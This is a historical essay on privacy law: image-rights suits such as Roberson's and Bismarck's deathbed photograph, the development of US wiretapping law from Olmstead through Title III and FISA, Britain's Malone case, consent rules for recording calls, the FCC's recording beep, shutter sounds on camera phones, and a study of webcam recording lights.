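It is also unclear how much the lawsuits did to end the trade in unauthorized portraits. Barbas reports that by 1910 an advertising journal was calling the use of random, irrelevant pictures passé. Photographs had become cheaper to take, and agencies and studios were selling pictures of willing models, so advertisers would have had less reason to use people's portraits without permission whatever the courts did.

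### The women who sued

In *The Face That Launched a Thousand Lawsuits* (2016), Lake argues that legal historians give Warren and Brandeis too much credit and that individual women did much to create the right to one's image. She read affidavits, pleadings and cross-examinations as well as the published opinions, and found women objecting in their own words to how others had used their pictures. Roberson's lawyer, Milton Gibbs, also campaigned for women's suffrage. The lawsuit claimed that any woman was entitled to keep her face "concealed from the observation of the public".

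The main precedents fit this account less neatly because the plaintiffs were male. They were an artist in Georgia, a senator in Kentucky whose picture had been used to sell kidney pills, and a boy in Missouri who appeared in a jeweller's advertisement. The H-Soz-Kult reviewer admires Lake's archival work but complains that she pays little attention to what lawyers were writing in their journals at the time. Lake's claim holds up best for the politics. A young woman brought the case that led to a public outcry and a statute, and the proposed federal ban concerned women's pictures.

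Lake also finds a drawback in the way women had to argue. They could win by appealing to feminine modesty, which gave them some control over their pictures but reinforced the idea that women belonged in private life. Protection also came with a view of how women should behave in Asbury Park, where the man who banned Kodaks had ordered bathers to wear stockings.

### Bismarck's deathbed and a Boston trolley

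On the night after Otto von Bismarck, the former German chancellor, died in 1898, photographers broke into the room where his body lay and took a picture. His children sued and, unlike Roberson, won. *Die Historische Entwicklung des Rechts am eigenen Bild*, a German legal history, explains how the Reichsgericht, the country's highest court, reached its decision. No rule in force covered photographs of this kind, so the judges relied on the Roman law principle that a wrongdoer must hand back whatever he gained by his wrong. The photographers had gained the picture by trespassing, so they had to let the family destroy it.

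Nearly everyone welcomed the result, but almost no one was satisfied with the reasoning, because it depended on trespass. If the photographers had come in as invited mourners, there would have been no trespass and perhaps no remedy. Lawyers argued for years over whether people had a right in their own image. Hugo Keyssner said they did, as part of their personality. Josef Kohler, a specialist in authors' rights, asked whether he was the author of his own body, and said the public was entitled to see the people who governed it.

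The law that the German parliament passed in January 1907 covered much more than deathbeds and advertising. It prohibits distributing or publicly displaying a person's picture without that person's consent, whether or not money is involved, and handing copies to a few individuals can count as distribution. It makes exceptions for figures of contemporary history, for people who merely appear in a landscape or a crowd, and for some works of art. The first exception reflects Kohler's point about rulers. In 1920 a court held that the German president, Friedrich Ebert, could not object to a published picture of him in bathing trunks. The provisions are still in force.

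A court victory on strained grounds can expose a gap in the law as well as a defeat can, and a legislature that argues about the principle for several years may end up with a broader rule. The *Media Law Handbook* calls the right to privacy a "uniquely American invention", which, given the German law, is fair only as a comparison with other English-speaking countries.

Events in Massachusetts in 2014 match those in New York much more closely. In 2010, Boston transit police arrested a man for trying to photograph up women's skirts on a trolley. Prosecutors charged him under a law against secretly photographing people who are nude or partly nude. On 5 March 2014, in *Commonwealth v. Robertson*, the state's highest court ruled that a woman riding a trolley in a skirt is not partly nude and ordered the charges dismissed. The next day, legislators passed a bill making it a crime to secretly photograph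 a person's intimate parts under or around their clothing, and the governor signed it on 7 March.

In this case the prosecution lost, and the women were involved only as victims. The judges also had less choice than Parker, because American courts do not stretch criminal statutes to cover new conduct. Otherwise the steps were the same, and the legislature again wrote a statute to fit the facts of the case. Unlike the 1903 act, the new statute covers taking a picture, even if no one publishes it.

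### What the law left alone

The Massachusetts act is therefore an exception, because most of the other rules in this section apply only when somebody uses or publishes a picture. The man who photographed bathers at Asbury Park and passed his album around among friends would not have violated New York's statute, or been liable under *Pavesich*, where the wrong was using a picture in an advertisement. The German law might have applied when he handed out copies, but it did not restrict taking pictures either. Germany did not make taking a picture a crime until 2004, and then only in homes and other places shielded from view.

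American plaintiffs generally had a claim only if their image was used in advertising, even when the camera had been hidden. In a 1918 Kansas case, a dry goods store had secretly filmed a woman, but the dispute was over its use of the film to advertise. Lake describes women who objected to appearing in early newsreel-style films of public places and faced the argument that the public had an interest in seeing them.

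When Parker ran for president in 1904, he complained that photographers were invading his privacy on the grounds of his own home. The 1903 act was little use to him, because the photographers wanted his picture for the news, not to sell a product. Roberson wrote him an open letter, which the New York Times printed under the headline "If I Can Be Photographed, Why Not You?" and newspapers across the country copied. She reminded him that he had needed sixteen pages to decide that she had no rights his court could protect.

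## How wiretapping came under law

New York's legislators changed the law within a year of Abigail Roberson losing her case, but wiretapping had no plaintiff who drew similar sympathy. Callers seldom found out that anyone had listened. Those who did were mostly defendants who learned of it when prosecutors used their conversations in court, and few voters felt sorry for them when they lost an appeal. California banned telegraph taps in 1862, but the United States had no workable national rule about who could tap a wire until 1968.

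### State bans and the hearings of 1916

The early laws treated wiretapping as a crime against business. Newspapers called the Williams case of 1864 a "new chapter in crime", according to The New Republic, and similar cases followed in New York and Washington, D.C. In 1899 speculators used a tap to send false cotton prices to the New Orleans exchange and made $170,000 from the panic. Legislators had such swindlers in mind and did not separate listening from sabotage. Washington State's act of 1909, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), made it a misdemeanour to "intercept, read or in any manner interrupt or delay" a message. It had no rule on whether courts could use what an illegal listener had heard.

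Police wiretapping became a public controversy in New York in 1916. Officers were tapping hundreds of telephones a year, partly to follow criminals and partly to suppress labour organising. Critics accused William Burns, the detective in the Cincinnati hotel couch case, of helping the police tap a leading law firm. State senator George Thompson held hearings, at which the mayor called wiretapping "essential to the protection of the community" and labour organisers asked for protection from it. Thompson's committee recommended restraining the police and prosecuting Burns. The hearings embarrassed the police but did not settle what they could lawfully do. Burns paid a $100 fine and five years later became director of the Bureau of Investigation, the forerunner of the FBI, where he approved frequent taps, including one on a U.S. senator.

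States then adopted different rules. According to Reason, some states, like California, banned tapping, others let police do it with a court order, and others had no statute. Federal prosecutors sometimes hid the source of their evidence when it came from a tap that broke state law.

### The trespass rule of 1928

Prohibition led federal agents to tap telephone lines. Fitsanakis (2022), a specialist reviewing Hochman's book *The Listeners*, notes that bootlegging gangs had tapped the police first, so the government was partly copying them.

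Roy Olmstead ran a liquor business in Seattle with at least 50 workers, two sea-going ships, a central office where staff took orders by telephone, and sales of more than $2 million a year. Federal agents hired an experienced lineman to tap eight telephones, listened for nearly five months and filled 775 pages with typed notes. The lineman connected his wires in the basement of the office building and in the streets near the suspects' houses, so nobody trespassed on the defendants' property. The federal prosecutor in charge of Prohibition cases "thoroughly disapproved" of wiretapping and refused to argue the case.

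The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a five-to-four majority, concluded that the agents had neither searched nor seized anything, because the amendment lists material things and the agents had used only their hearing. He reasoned that the wires outside a house were no more part of it than the highway they ran along. He argued that the amendment protected a sealed letter in the post but not a telephone call because the government carried the mail itself and forbade anyone else to open it, while it took no such care of telephone messages. He thought that a person who installs a telephone intends to project his voice to people outside.

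Olmstead's lawyers also argued that the evidence should be excluded because the agents had committed a crime under Washington State law by tapping the phones. Taft replied that courts traditionally did not ask how a party had obtained its evidence unless the Constitution required it, and that a state could not set rules of evidence for federal courts.

Justice Louis Brandeis, who had argued for a right to privacy in 1890, dissented. His detailed rules had then covered only publishing, but he now argued that listening itself was wrong, at least when the government did it. He reasoned that the amendment mentioned houses and papers because, when it was adopted, officials could get at a man's secrets only by force. He thought judges should protect the same interest against newer methods, and predicted that the government would one day reproduce papers in court without taking them from the drawer.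 He also thought a tap was worse than an opened letter, because it exposed everyone who used the line and everyone they spoke to. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented on narrower grounds. He was not prepared to say that the Constitution covered Olmstead, but he thought it "a less evil that some criminals should escape" than that the government should pay for crimes.

The text of the amendment supported Taft, and he left Congress free to bar intercepted calls as evidence in federal trials. But Brandeis could cite cases in which the Court had already gone beyond that text. In one, a soldier had taken a suspect's papers while pretending to make a friendly visit, and the Court had called this a search. Taft distinguished that case because the soldier had entered an office and taken something tangible.

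His rule was easy to apply, but it made protection depend on where an officer put the microphone, even when the loss of privacy was the same. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), the Court allowed evidence from a device that agents had held against an office wall from the next room. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), it excluded evidence from a spike microphone because the police had pushed it through a wall until it touched the suspects' heating duct.

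### How the government read section 605

Under section 605 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1934, no person could "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents without the sender's authority. The word "and" made it unclear whether the section banned all tapping or only tapping followed by disclosure. Hochman, as quoted in The Nation's *What Was the Wiretap?*, regards the results as close to catastrophic, largely because of that word.

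*Testimony of the Honorable Edward H. Levi* (Levi, 1975), given to a Senate committee while Levi was attorney general, presents the Justice Department's account of its wiretapping policy. In 1928, before Taft confirmed the power to tap telephones, an attorney general had forbidden the Bureau of Investigation to use it for any reason. The policy changed after the Prohibition agents, who were used to tapping, moved into the department. By the end of 1931, bureau chiefs could approve taps on bootlegging syndicates and in other serious cases.

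In the first *Nardone* case, in 1937, the department argued that section 605 did not apply to federal officers. The Supreme Court disagreed and excluded evidence from the taps. In the second *Nardone* case, in 1939, the Court also excluded evidence that agents had found by following up what they overheard.

Accounts differ on whether the Court had now banned listening itself. The Nation writes that it did so in 1937. Levi understood the decision to cover only interception followed by disclosure, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Wiretapping and Electronic Surveillance* (1974) records its chairman's statement that the Court never decided the question. The chairman is probably right about the *Nardone* rulings. The agents had disclosed the calls by testifying about them at trial, so the justices did not need to decide whether listening without disclosure was also illegal.

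In March 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson banned all wiretapping by the department, but the ban lasted only about two months. On 21 May, with German armies advancing through France, President Franklin Roosevelt sent Jackson a memorandum telling him to approve listening devices against suspected spies and subversives, and to limit them as far as possible to aliens. Roosevelt also wrote that wiretapping was "almost bound to lead to abuse of civil rights". The department's lawyers argued that an agent broke section 605 only if he passed a conversation to outsiders. Under that reading, agents could listen, write reports and circulate them inside the government.

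The FBI put in 6 telephone taps in 1940 and 519 in 1945, by Levi's figures, which count a tap again each time agents reinstalled it. The permission also widened in 1946, when Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew it, citing "a very substantial increase in crime" as well as subversion, and Truman agreed. In 1952 Attorney General McGrath told the FBI that he would not approve microphones that agents had to trespass to install. FBI records still show 63 microphones that year and 52 the next, although agents may have placed some without trespassing. Attorney General Herbert Brownell lifted the restriction in 1954.

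Section 605 therefore kept federal taps out of court and did little else. Local police often tapped lines through informal arrangements with the telephone company that left no written record. Corporations also ignored the law. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a Senate committee in the 1930s found companies hiring detectives to tap union lines. According to Hochman, private detectives in New York in the 1950s tapped more lines to catch cheating spouses than the police did to catch criminals. Congressional committees held at least 16 sets of hearings on wiretapping between 1934 and 1967 without producing a comprehensive law. *The Eavesdroppers*, a 1959 study by the lawyer Samuel Dash, blamed confusion in the law, whereas earlier writers had blamed rogue tappers or weak telephone systems.

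### Berger and Katz

The Supreme Court changed the law on wiretapping and eavesdropping twice in 1967. In *Berger v. New York*, it struck down the state's eavesdropping statute as too broad, and its list of the statute's faults showed legislators what a better one would need.

*Katz v. United States* followed in December. FBI agents had recorded Charles Katz placing illegal bets from a public telephone booth in Los Angeles, using a microphone fixed to the outside. Because they had not entered the booth, under Taft's rule there had been no search. The justices decided that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", and that a man who shuts the door of a booth to keep out listeners is entitled to assume that nobody is recording him. Black, the only dissenter, objected that the Court had until then always refused to treat eavesdropping as a search.

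The justices objected that the FBI agents had listened to Katz without asking a judge. The agents had listened only to him and only at the times he usually called, and the opinion suggested that a judge could properly have approved this. Congress now knew that a tap needed a judge's order and roughly what that order had to contain. Parker's opinion had given New York's legislators similar guidance in 1902.

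### What Title III gave and took away

Senator Edward Long of Missouri wanted much less wiretapping. At one of his hearings in 1965, the private detective Harold Lipset showed a martini with a listening device hidden in the olive. He finished by playing a recording of his own opening statement. Long's Right of Privacy Act of 1967 would have banned wiretapping by both police and private detectives. President Johnson supported a ban with an exception for national security, and his attorney general testified that electronic surveillance was "incompatible with a free society".

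Riots in Newark, Detroit and other cities that summer made Congress more willing to allow police wiretapping. Senator John McClellan of Arkansas, a segregationist, added it to a large crime bill, and few members would vote against the bill after the assassination of Robert Kennedy. Johnson signed it in June 1968 as the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, whose wiretapping rules are known as Title III.

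An investigator who wants a Title III order has to satisfy a judge on several points, and has duties after the listening ends:

- **Approval.** The attorney general or a designated assistant must authorise a federal application before any judge sees it. In the states, the chief prosecutor does so.
- **Grounds.** There must be probable cause that someone has committed or is about to commit a crime on the act's list, and that the tap will pick up conversations about it.
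- **Necessity.** The application must explain why ordinary methods have failed, or why they would be too dangerous or unlikely to work.
- **Limits.** The order describes the kind of conversation and the crime, and names the target if the police know who it is. Officers must try not to listen to unrelated calls. The order lasts at most 30 days, but a judge can extend it.
- **Notice.** Within 90 days of the end of the tap, the people named in the order must receive notice of it, unless a judge postpones this for good cause. Judges and prosecutors also report each order to the court administrators, who report to Congress.

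Police can listen for 48 hours without an order in an emergency. The federal act also requires no order if a participant in the conversation agrees to its recording.

The notice requirement was the most important change for people who never stood trial. Before, someone the police overheard but did not charge would probably never have known about the wiretap.

Courts enforced the act's formalities. John Mitchell, Nixon's first attorney general, had let his executive assistant approve applications that only Mitchell or a designated assistant attorney general could approve under the act. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974) the Supreme Court excluded evidence from a tap approved this way, which put many other prosecutions at risk. The 30-day limit has been less strict in practice. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, a California judge extended one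 order in a drugs case ten times, to a total of 330 days. The Court in *Berger* had objected to 60 days, but New York's old law had required only a single showing to a judge for the whole period.

Congress let police tap with a warrant, and in return made private wiretapping a crime and let victims sue for damages. Long got half of what he wanted, and the police got more than they had ever had in law, because prosecutors could now use intercepted calls in federal trials. The ban on private wiretapping is still in use, though the kind of detective it was aimed at is gone. *Reviewing 2025's Most Pertinent Wiretap Developments* (Bryan, Brennan and Giuliano, 2025) describes a record year for lawsuits under federal and state wiretap statutes over the tracking of people's behaviour on websites.

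Hochman argues that police were allowed to wiretap because of racial politics. The evidence is strong for McClellan, who defended Title III as a way to bug rooms where the Black activists Stokely Carmichael and H. Rap Brown were meeting. It is less clear whether race explains how police used the law, since in the 1970s they used it mainly against gambling. Hochman also claims that police wiretapping has followed racial lines since the 1960s, which Fitsanakis finds interesting but not supported by enough evidence.

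### National security and the act of 1978

Title III did not limit whatever power the president had to wiretap for national defence. Federal agents had claimed that power since 1940, and the Nixon administration extended the claim to domestic political groups. Time's *The New Line on Wiretapping* objected that abuses would be hard to discover without a court, because an eavesdropper works in secret, whereas a policeman usually fires his gun in public.

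The Supreme Court ruled in 1972, in a case named after the trial judge, Damon Keith, that the president needed a warrant to tap even suspected bombers if no foreign power was involved. The justices left open whether he needed one for foreign agents, and the administration went on tapping those without a judge's approval. The government installed 190 such taps and 42 microphones in 1974, by Levi's count, compared with 728 court orders under Title III.

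In a Senate speech in July 1974, preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Privacy* file, Gaylord Nelson listed people the government had wiretapped in the name of national security. They included Martin Luther King, the columnist Joseph Kraft, and 17 journalists and officials suspected of involvement in leaks, some of whom had no access to the leaked information. Nelson wanted to require a warrant for every tap, and he pointed out that judges almost never refused one. In October 1975 the Church Committee opened public hearings, recorded in *Intelligence Activities* (1975), on the National Security Agency, whose name most Americans did not yet know.

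The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a special court that meets in secret and approves taps inside the United States on foreign powers and their agents. The government does not need evidence of a listed crime, but it has to show probable cause that the target is such an agent. Most targets never receive notice. This protects people much less than Title III does, because they cannot challenge a tap they do not know about. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised taps on some calls without the court's approval, and the public did not learn of it for four years. Congress changed the act in 2008 to allow much of what he had done.

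### Britain's route through Strasbourg

British police tapped telephones for decades on the authority of a minister's warrant, which no statute required or regulated. In 1978, at the trial of James Malone, an antiques dealer accused of handling stolen goods, prosecutors admitted that the police had listened in on his telephone. Malone sued and lost. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, reasoned that tapping at the telephone exchange involved no trespass and that English law did not otherwise forbid it, though he added that the subject "cries out for legislation". Taft had similarly invited Congress to legislate.

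Parliament did not respond until another court intervened. In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had breached Malone's right to respect for private life because English law did not make reasonably clear when the police could tap phones. The judges did not object to tapping criminals in itself. Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act the next year.

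The act made unauthorised tapping a crime, as Title III had, and set up a tribunal for complaints and a commissioner to review warrants. It gave the Strasbourg judges the clear rules they had asked for but left the old practice mostly in place. Ministers, not judges, still issued the warrants. Intercepted calls stayed out of court, so a defendant in Britain seldom had the chance Berger and Katz had to challenge a tap when the prosecutor used it.

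### How much the police have tapped since 1968

The Nation reports Hochman's finding that orders for taps and bugs rose fivefold at both the state and federal levels in the years after Title III. The yearly counts in *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a table the privacy campaign group EPIC compiled from court administrators' reports, support this only roughly. Total orders rose fivefold, from 174 in 1968 to 864 in 1973, but the act was in force for only half of 1968. Between 1969 and 1973, state orders nearly tripled and federal orders quadrupled.

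After 1973 the total fell for most of the decade. It grew again in the 1980s, as the government began using taps in its campaign against drugs, and peaked in 2015.

| Year | Federal orders | State orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 33 | 268 | 301 |
| 1973 | 130 | 734 | 864 |
| 1979 | 87 | 466 | 553 |
| 1989 | 310 | 453 | 763 |
| 1999 | 601 | 749 | 1,350 |
| 2009 | 663 | 1,713 | 2,376 |
| 2015 | 1,403 | 2,745 | 4,148 |
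| 2025 | 873 | 862 | 1,735 |

The figures up to 2015 are from EPIC and those for 2025 from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

Judges refused very few of these requests. EPIC's yearly figures for 1968 to 2018 add up to about 73,000 orders and 44 refusals. The figures do not show whether judges were too easily satisfied or prosecutors, who had to get high-level approval first, brought only strong applications.

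The main limit on tapping has probably been cost. An attempt in the late 1970s to listen to Roy Williams, a leader of the Teamsters union, cost more than $1 million and picked up the calls of more than 2,000 people. The average tap in 2025 cost $92,963. Officers still have to listen to calls as they come in and decide which ones to stop listening to.

Wiretap orders fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, and by 24% in 2025 alone. Administrators attribute part of the recent drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose taps fell from 1,157 to 416 after it cleared a backlog in 2024. Encryption may also have made tapping less attractive, though the report does not list it as a cause. Officials encountered encryption in 525 taps in 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them.

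The counts exclude taps under FISA and recordings to which one of the parties had consented, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). A single order can also cover many communications, and one federal tap in 2025 intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days. Nobody counted the illegal taps before 1968, so the rise after that year partly reflects police taps that were now being documented.

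### Did permission make tapping normal?

Hochman believes Title III changed what Americans thought of wiretapping. "Almost overnight," he writes, "what was embattled became mundane." According to The Nation, his main evidence is a pair of polls. In the late 1960s Gallup found that 46% approved of police surveillance under a warrant, and by 1974 the Chicago Tribune reported nearly 70% approval.

The New Republic instead reports that fewer than half of Americans in 1969 believed the police should *never* tap, even with a warrant. If that were right, many people already accepted some police tapping, and there would be less change to explain. It is probably a mistake, because the reviewer cites the figure as evidence of public resistance. Still, part of the rise could come from differences in the questions asked, since one figure is from a Gallup poll and the other is from a newspaper's report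 of another survey.

The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, points the other way. It asked, "Everything considered, would you say that you approve or disapprove of wiretapping?" The wording never changed, so the answers can be compared from year to year. In 1974, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward wiretapping*, 16% approved and 80% disapproved. Approval rose to 26% in 1989, at the height of the campaign against drugs. By 1994, after 26 years of legal police wiretapping, it was back to 18%, and 76% still disapproved of wiretapping in general.

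Yet in 1974 a Harris poll found 63% in favour of federal wiretapping and 28% against, according to the Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, which does not give the exact question. In a poll dated December 1973, Harris had also found that 75% agreed that "wiretapping and spying under the excuse of national security" seriously threatened privacy. The word "excuse" encouraged people to agree. The two results make more sense if people were answering different questions than if they had a single opinion of wiretapping.

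Survey experiments show that support for government surveillance depends partly on how the question is worded. In Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013), about 2,000 people each heard a randomly chosen description of a government data programme. Adding the words "with court approval" raised support by 12 points, and saying that the programme was part of anti-terrorism efforts raised it by 9. Support was lowest, at 16%, when the description said the government collected recordings or the text of emails and mentioned neither court approval nor terrorism. The most popular description won 41%. A 2006 experiment described in Gallup's *Where Do Americans Stand on the Wiretapping Issue?* found a smaller effect. Approval of President Bush's wiretapping was 46% when the question gave no reason for it and 53% when the question mentioned terrorism.

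These effects are large, but they don't explain the whole gap between 16% and nearly 70%. The rest probably comes from the General Social Survey question, which doesn't mention police, a suspect or a judge. Respondents could have pictured a jealous husband or a burglar in a rival's campaign office as easily as a detective with a warrant. They had reason to in 1974, when, according to CrimeReads, many people believed that electronic surveillance was everywhere. CrimeReads describes Watergate as confirming that belief more than causing it.

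On this reading, the polls support a narrower version of Hochman's thesis. Many Americans came to accept police tapping under a warrant, but most still disliked wiretapping. The surveys cannot show that Title III caused this acceptance, because fear of crime could have led to both the law and the change in opinion.

A shift in public opinion suggests that the warrant itself mattered. Hochman writes that for much of the century most Americans tolerated tapping for national security and disapproved of it for ordinary crime. By 1974 this seems to have reversed. More than 30 members of Congress were sponsoring bills to restrict eavesdropping, and much of the alarm was about national security taps, which didn't need a judge's approval. Police taps, which did, drew much less. Watergate explains some of the shift, since the scandals concerned taps by the White House. But the preference for a judge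 outlasted the scandals, and a later Cato Institute survey found 76% against letting police monitor criminal suspects' calls without a court order.

Terrorism weakened the public's preference for court approval of wiretaps. In six polls from early 2006 that Gallup compared, all of which mentioned suspected terrorists, 47% to 56% of respondents accepted wiretaps without it.

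## Consent rules and recording signals

Title III protects callers from eavesdropping by outsiders, but it does little to stop one party to a call from recording the other, because it requires only one party's consent. Lawmakers who want to protect the other party can require that person's consent or a signal that makes the recording obvious. American authorities have tried both for telephone calls. The consent rules are still in force, but the federal government no longer requires the signal.

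### One-party and all-party consent

Under *one-party consent*, anyone taking part in a conversation may record it without telling the others. Under *all-party consent*, everyone has to agree. Federal law follows the one-party rule, except for people who record in order to commit a crime or a tort. Most states and the District of Columbia do the same. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent for at least some conversations. The count is approximate because some states' rules depend on the type of conversation. Oregon, for example, lets one party record a telephone call but generally requires anyone recording a face-to-face conversation to tell the others.

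Supporters of one-party consent argue that people who confide in someone risk having their words repeated, and that a recording only makes the repetition accurate. The rule also lets someone who is receiving threats collect proof. One objection to the first argument is the telephone companies' warning in the 1940s that recorders endangered the "privacy and informality" of calls. People talk loosely to a listener whose memory will fade, and would choose their words more carefully if they thought a stranger might one day hear them exactly.

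Calls between states can fall under both rules at once. The question reached the White House in 1983 because Charles Wick, director of the U.S. Information Agency, had been taping some of his own calls. Roberts (1983), then a White House staff lawyer and later Chief Justice, found in *Telephone Recording Inquiry* that neither federal nor District of Columbia law prohibited the taping, but that California and Florida required both parties' consent.

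Suppose Wick had taped a call from his Washington office to a friend in Los Angeles. Federal law allowed it, because Wick was a party to the call and had no criminal purpose. District law allowed it too. California law prohibited it without the friend's consent, and Title III lets states protect callers more strictly. The result would depend on which law a court applied.

A friend who sued in California today would have a good chance of winning. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's supreme court applied California law to a brokerage whose Atlanta office had recorded calls with Californian clients without telling them, although Georgia requires only one party's consent. The court let the clients seek an order against further recording but refused damages for past calls, because the firm could reasonably have relied on Georgia law. Later firms can hardly make that argument.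 A company with customers in many states is safest if it follows the strictest rule everywhere.

Consent rules help explain why so many business calls begin with an announcement that the company may record them. Courts generally treat a caller who hears the announcement and stays on the line as having consented, so companies can satisfy the rules by making the announcement. This consent is weak, since a customer who objects may have no other way to reach the company.

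### The beep of 1947

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service between states, began investigating recording machines in October 1945. Its report and orders trace the growth in telephone recording to the war. Telephone recorders had existed for about 30 years, but few people had wanted one. The Army Signal Corps started recording War Department calls in 1938, and at first its switchboard operators warned the caller. By 1940 officials wanted so many recorders that the Corps attached them to individual telephones and dropped the warning. By 1946 about 19,000 recorders were in use in the United States, at $280 to $950 each. Businesses used them to take down orders, contract terms and news reports.

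Most telephone companies' terms of service prohibited customers from attaching their own equipment to the line. The Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones, had not enforced this against recorders during the war and now had to decide what to do about them. Nobody at the FCC's hearings opposed recorders altogether, but participants disagreed about whether callers had to be warned that they were being recorded. Bell wanted to prohibit any recording without the full knowledge and consent of everyone on the call. The manufacturers thought no specific warning was necessary, because extension telephones and shared lines already let outsiders listen in.

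The FCC compared four kinds of warning:

| Warning | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | A device sounds a short note throughout the call | People would not know what it meant |
| Recorded voice | A voice announces the recording about every 15 seconds | Each announcement interrupts the call for 3 seconds |
| Operator | An operator announces the recorder before the call starts | It would cost about $5 a month per line, and someone who joined late would miss it |
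| Directory | An asterisk marks subscribers who own recorders, as in England and Sweden | People who receive a call do not look up the caller |

In its order of 26 November 1947, the FCC specified a tone of 1,400 cycles per second, lasting a fifth of a second and as loud as average speech on the line. The device had to repeat the tone every 12 to 15 seconds while the recorder ran. In 1948 the FCC raised the upper limit to 18 seconds to make the devices cheaper.

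Bell had objected that nobody could teach the public what the tone meant. The FCC replied that a strange, recurring noise would make people suspicious enough to ask. It also planned to have telephone companies print a full-page explanation in every directory and offer a number that people could dial to hear the tone. The companies complained about the expense, and the FCC dropped both measures, though they were the most likely to answer Bell's objection. It settled for an "appropriate publicity program" and left the details to the companies.

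The rule took effect on 30 June 1948. It applied only to interstate and international calls, and interstate calls made up 1.3% of American calls in 1944. The FCC left all other calls to state regulators.

### Why the beep disappeared

The FCC restricted silent recording indirectly, by making telephone companies require the beep in their tariffs, the published terms on which they served customers. A customer who recorded without the beep could lose telephone service, and Roberts found no other penalty. In theory a court could also order the customer to stop.

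Catching people who recorded calls illegally was the harder problem. Some recorders didn't need to be connected to the line, because a coil on or under the desk could pick up the call from the telephone's magnetic field. The FCC had found in 1947 that this had no perceptible effect on the telephone, so the telephone company would not notice it. Neither would the other party, since an illegally recorded call sounded just like an unrecorded one.

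Twenty years later the commissioners argued over a small extension of the rule. The tariffs covered only recorders that customers provided, so telephone companies could still record the public without a beep. In September 1966 an officer of the General Telephone System, the largest group outside Bell, told a Senate subcommittee that its companies were doing this. The FCC's *Amendment of Part 64 of the Commission's Rules* (1967) proposed requiring telephone companies to use the beep too.

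Commissioner Lee Loevinger dissented, arguing that the proposal would affect only one company, which had committed no abuse, and not the customers who probably had. He wanted the FCC to forbid everyone within its jurisdiction to record without the tone. Kenneth Cox replied that the FCC had no staff to enforce such a ban, which would be "a dead letter", and that telephone companies were better placed to detect violations. Nicholas Johnson voted for the proposal but said it would remove only "a flyspeck" from the national privacy problem. He also quoted Loevinger, who had told Congress as an FCC spokesman that the agency lacked the resources for an extensive effort.

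Loevinger was probably right about where the abuses were, but Cox's prediction about a direct ban also seems sound. Cox's confidence in the telephone companies, however, seems inconsistent with what the FCC had learned about coils in 1947.

After Congress passed Title III in 1968, a person who secretly taped his own interstate call broke the telephone company's terms but committed no federal crime. In November 1983 the FCC proposed to rescind the beep rule, on the grounds that it was unenforceable and that Congress had since dealt with the subject. The Wick affair reached Roberts six weeks later. Wick's equipment did not beep, so callers depended on him to tell them they were being recorded. A statement drafted for him said he had often done so but, "in haste", not always.

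The FCC kept part of the rule. By 2012 an FCC consumer guide described a version that applied only to telephone companies, whose inclusion had divided the commissioners in 1967. These companies could get everyone's consent beforehand, announce the recording at the start or use the beep. In 2013, after a petition from the industry association USTelecom, the FCC stopped applying this version too. The FCC's *Modernizing Common Carrier Rules* (2017) deleted the text so that nobody would think it still applied. The FCC had invited comments on the deletion and received none.

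### Shutter sounds in Japan and South Korea

When phones gained cameras, Japanese and South Korean companies adopted a recording signal. In Japan, manufacturers and network operators made camera phones play a shutter sound that users could not switch off, mainly to deter men from secretly photographing women on trains. The companies agreed to this in the early 2000s, and no statute requires it. In South Korea, an industry standards body set the volume in 2004 at 60 to 68 decibels, about as loud as conversation.

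The shutter sound had two advantages over the beep. Phone makers built it in, so buyers got it automatically, and people could hear it with their backs turned. But it plays only as the photographer takes the picture, too late to prevent it, so its use is to expose the photographer to everyone in the carriage. Someone determined to avoid the sound can use a phone from abroad or a silent camera app, while parents photographing a sleeping baby have to put up with it.

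It is hard to tell how much secret photography the shutter sound has prevented. Arrest figures count only photographers who were caught, and a loud shutter makes them easier to catch, so a rise in arrests could mean that the sound was working.

### Do people notice a recording light?

Makers of laptops and camera glasses have mostly signalled recording with lights, which are silent and cheap. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested the small light beside a laptop's webcam. They invited 98 people to a laboratory, supposedly for a study of how people do computer tasks. Each participant spent at least ten minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment, the webcam and its blue light came on for ten seconds. Both came on again later, while the participant filled in a paper questionnaire in front of the laptop.

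The researchers then asked whether anything unexpected had happened. For the computer task, 28% mentioned the light or the camera, and 45% chose the light when given a list of possible events. Of the participants who let the team use their webcam recordings, 49% had looked into the camera, which supports the higher figure. During the paper task, at most 5% noticed anything.

Noticing the light also did not always mean understanding it. Of the 44 people who picked the light from the list, 20 did not pick "the webcam began recording", though some may have thought they could choose only one answer. But in a separate online survey, 19 people had seen their own webcam light come on when they were not using the camera, and 18 of them took it for normal behaviour or somebody's mistake.

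A second experiment with 81 people added a blinking red camera symbol that filled the screen. The share who noticed the signal rose from 41% to 93% during the computer task and from 5% to 59% during the paper task. But only 25% of those who had the symbol reported that the webcam was recording, compared with 38% of those who had only the light. That difference could be due to chance, but the larger signal did not improve understanding.

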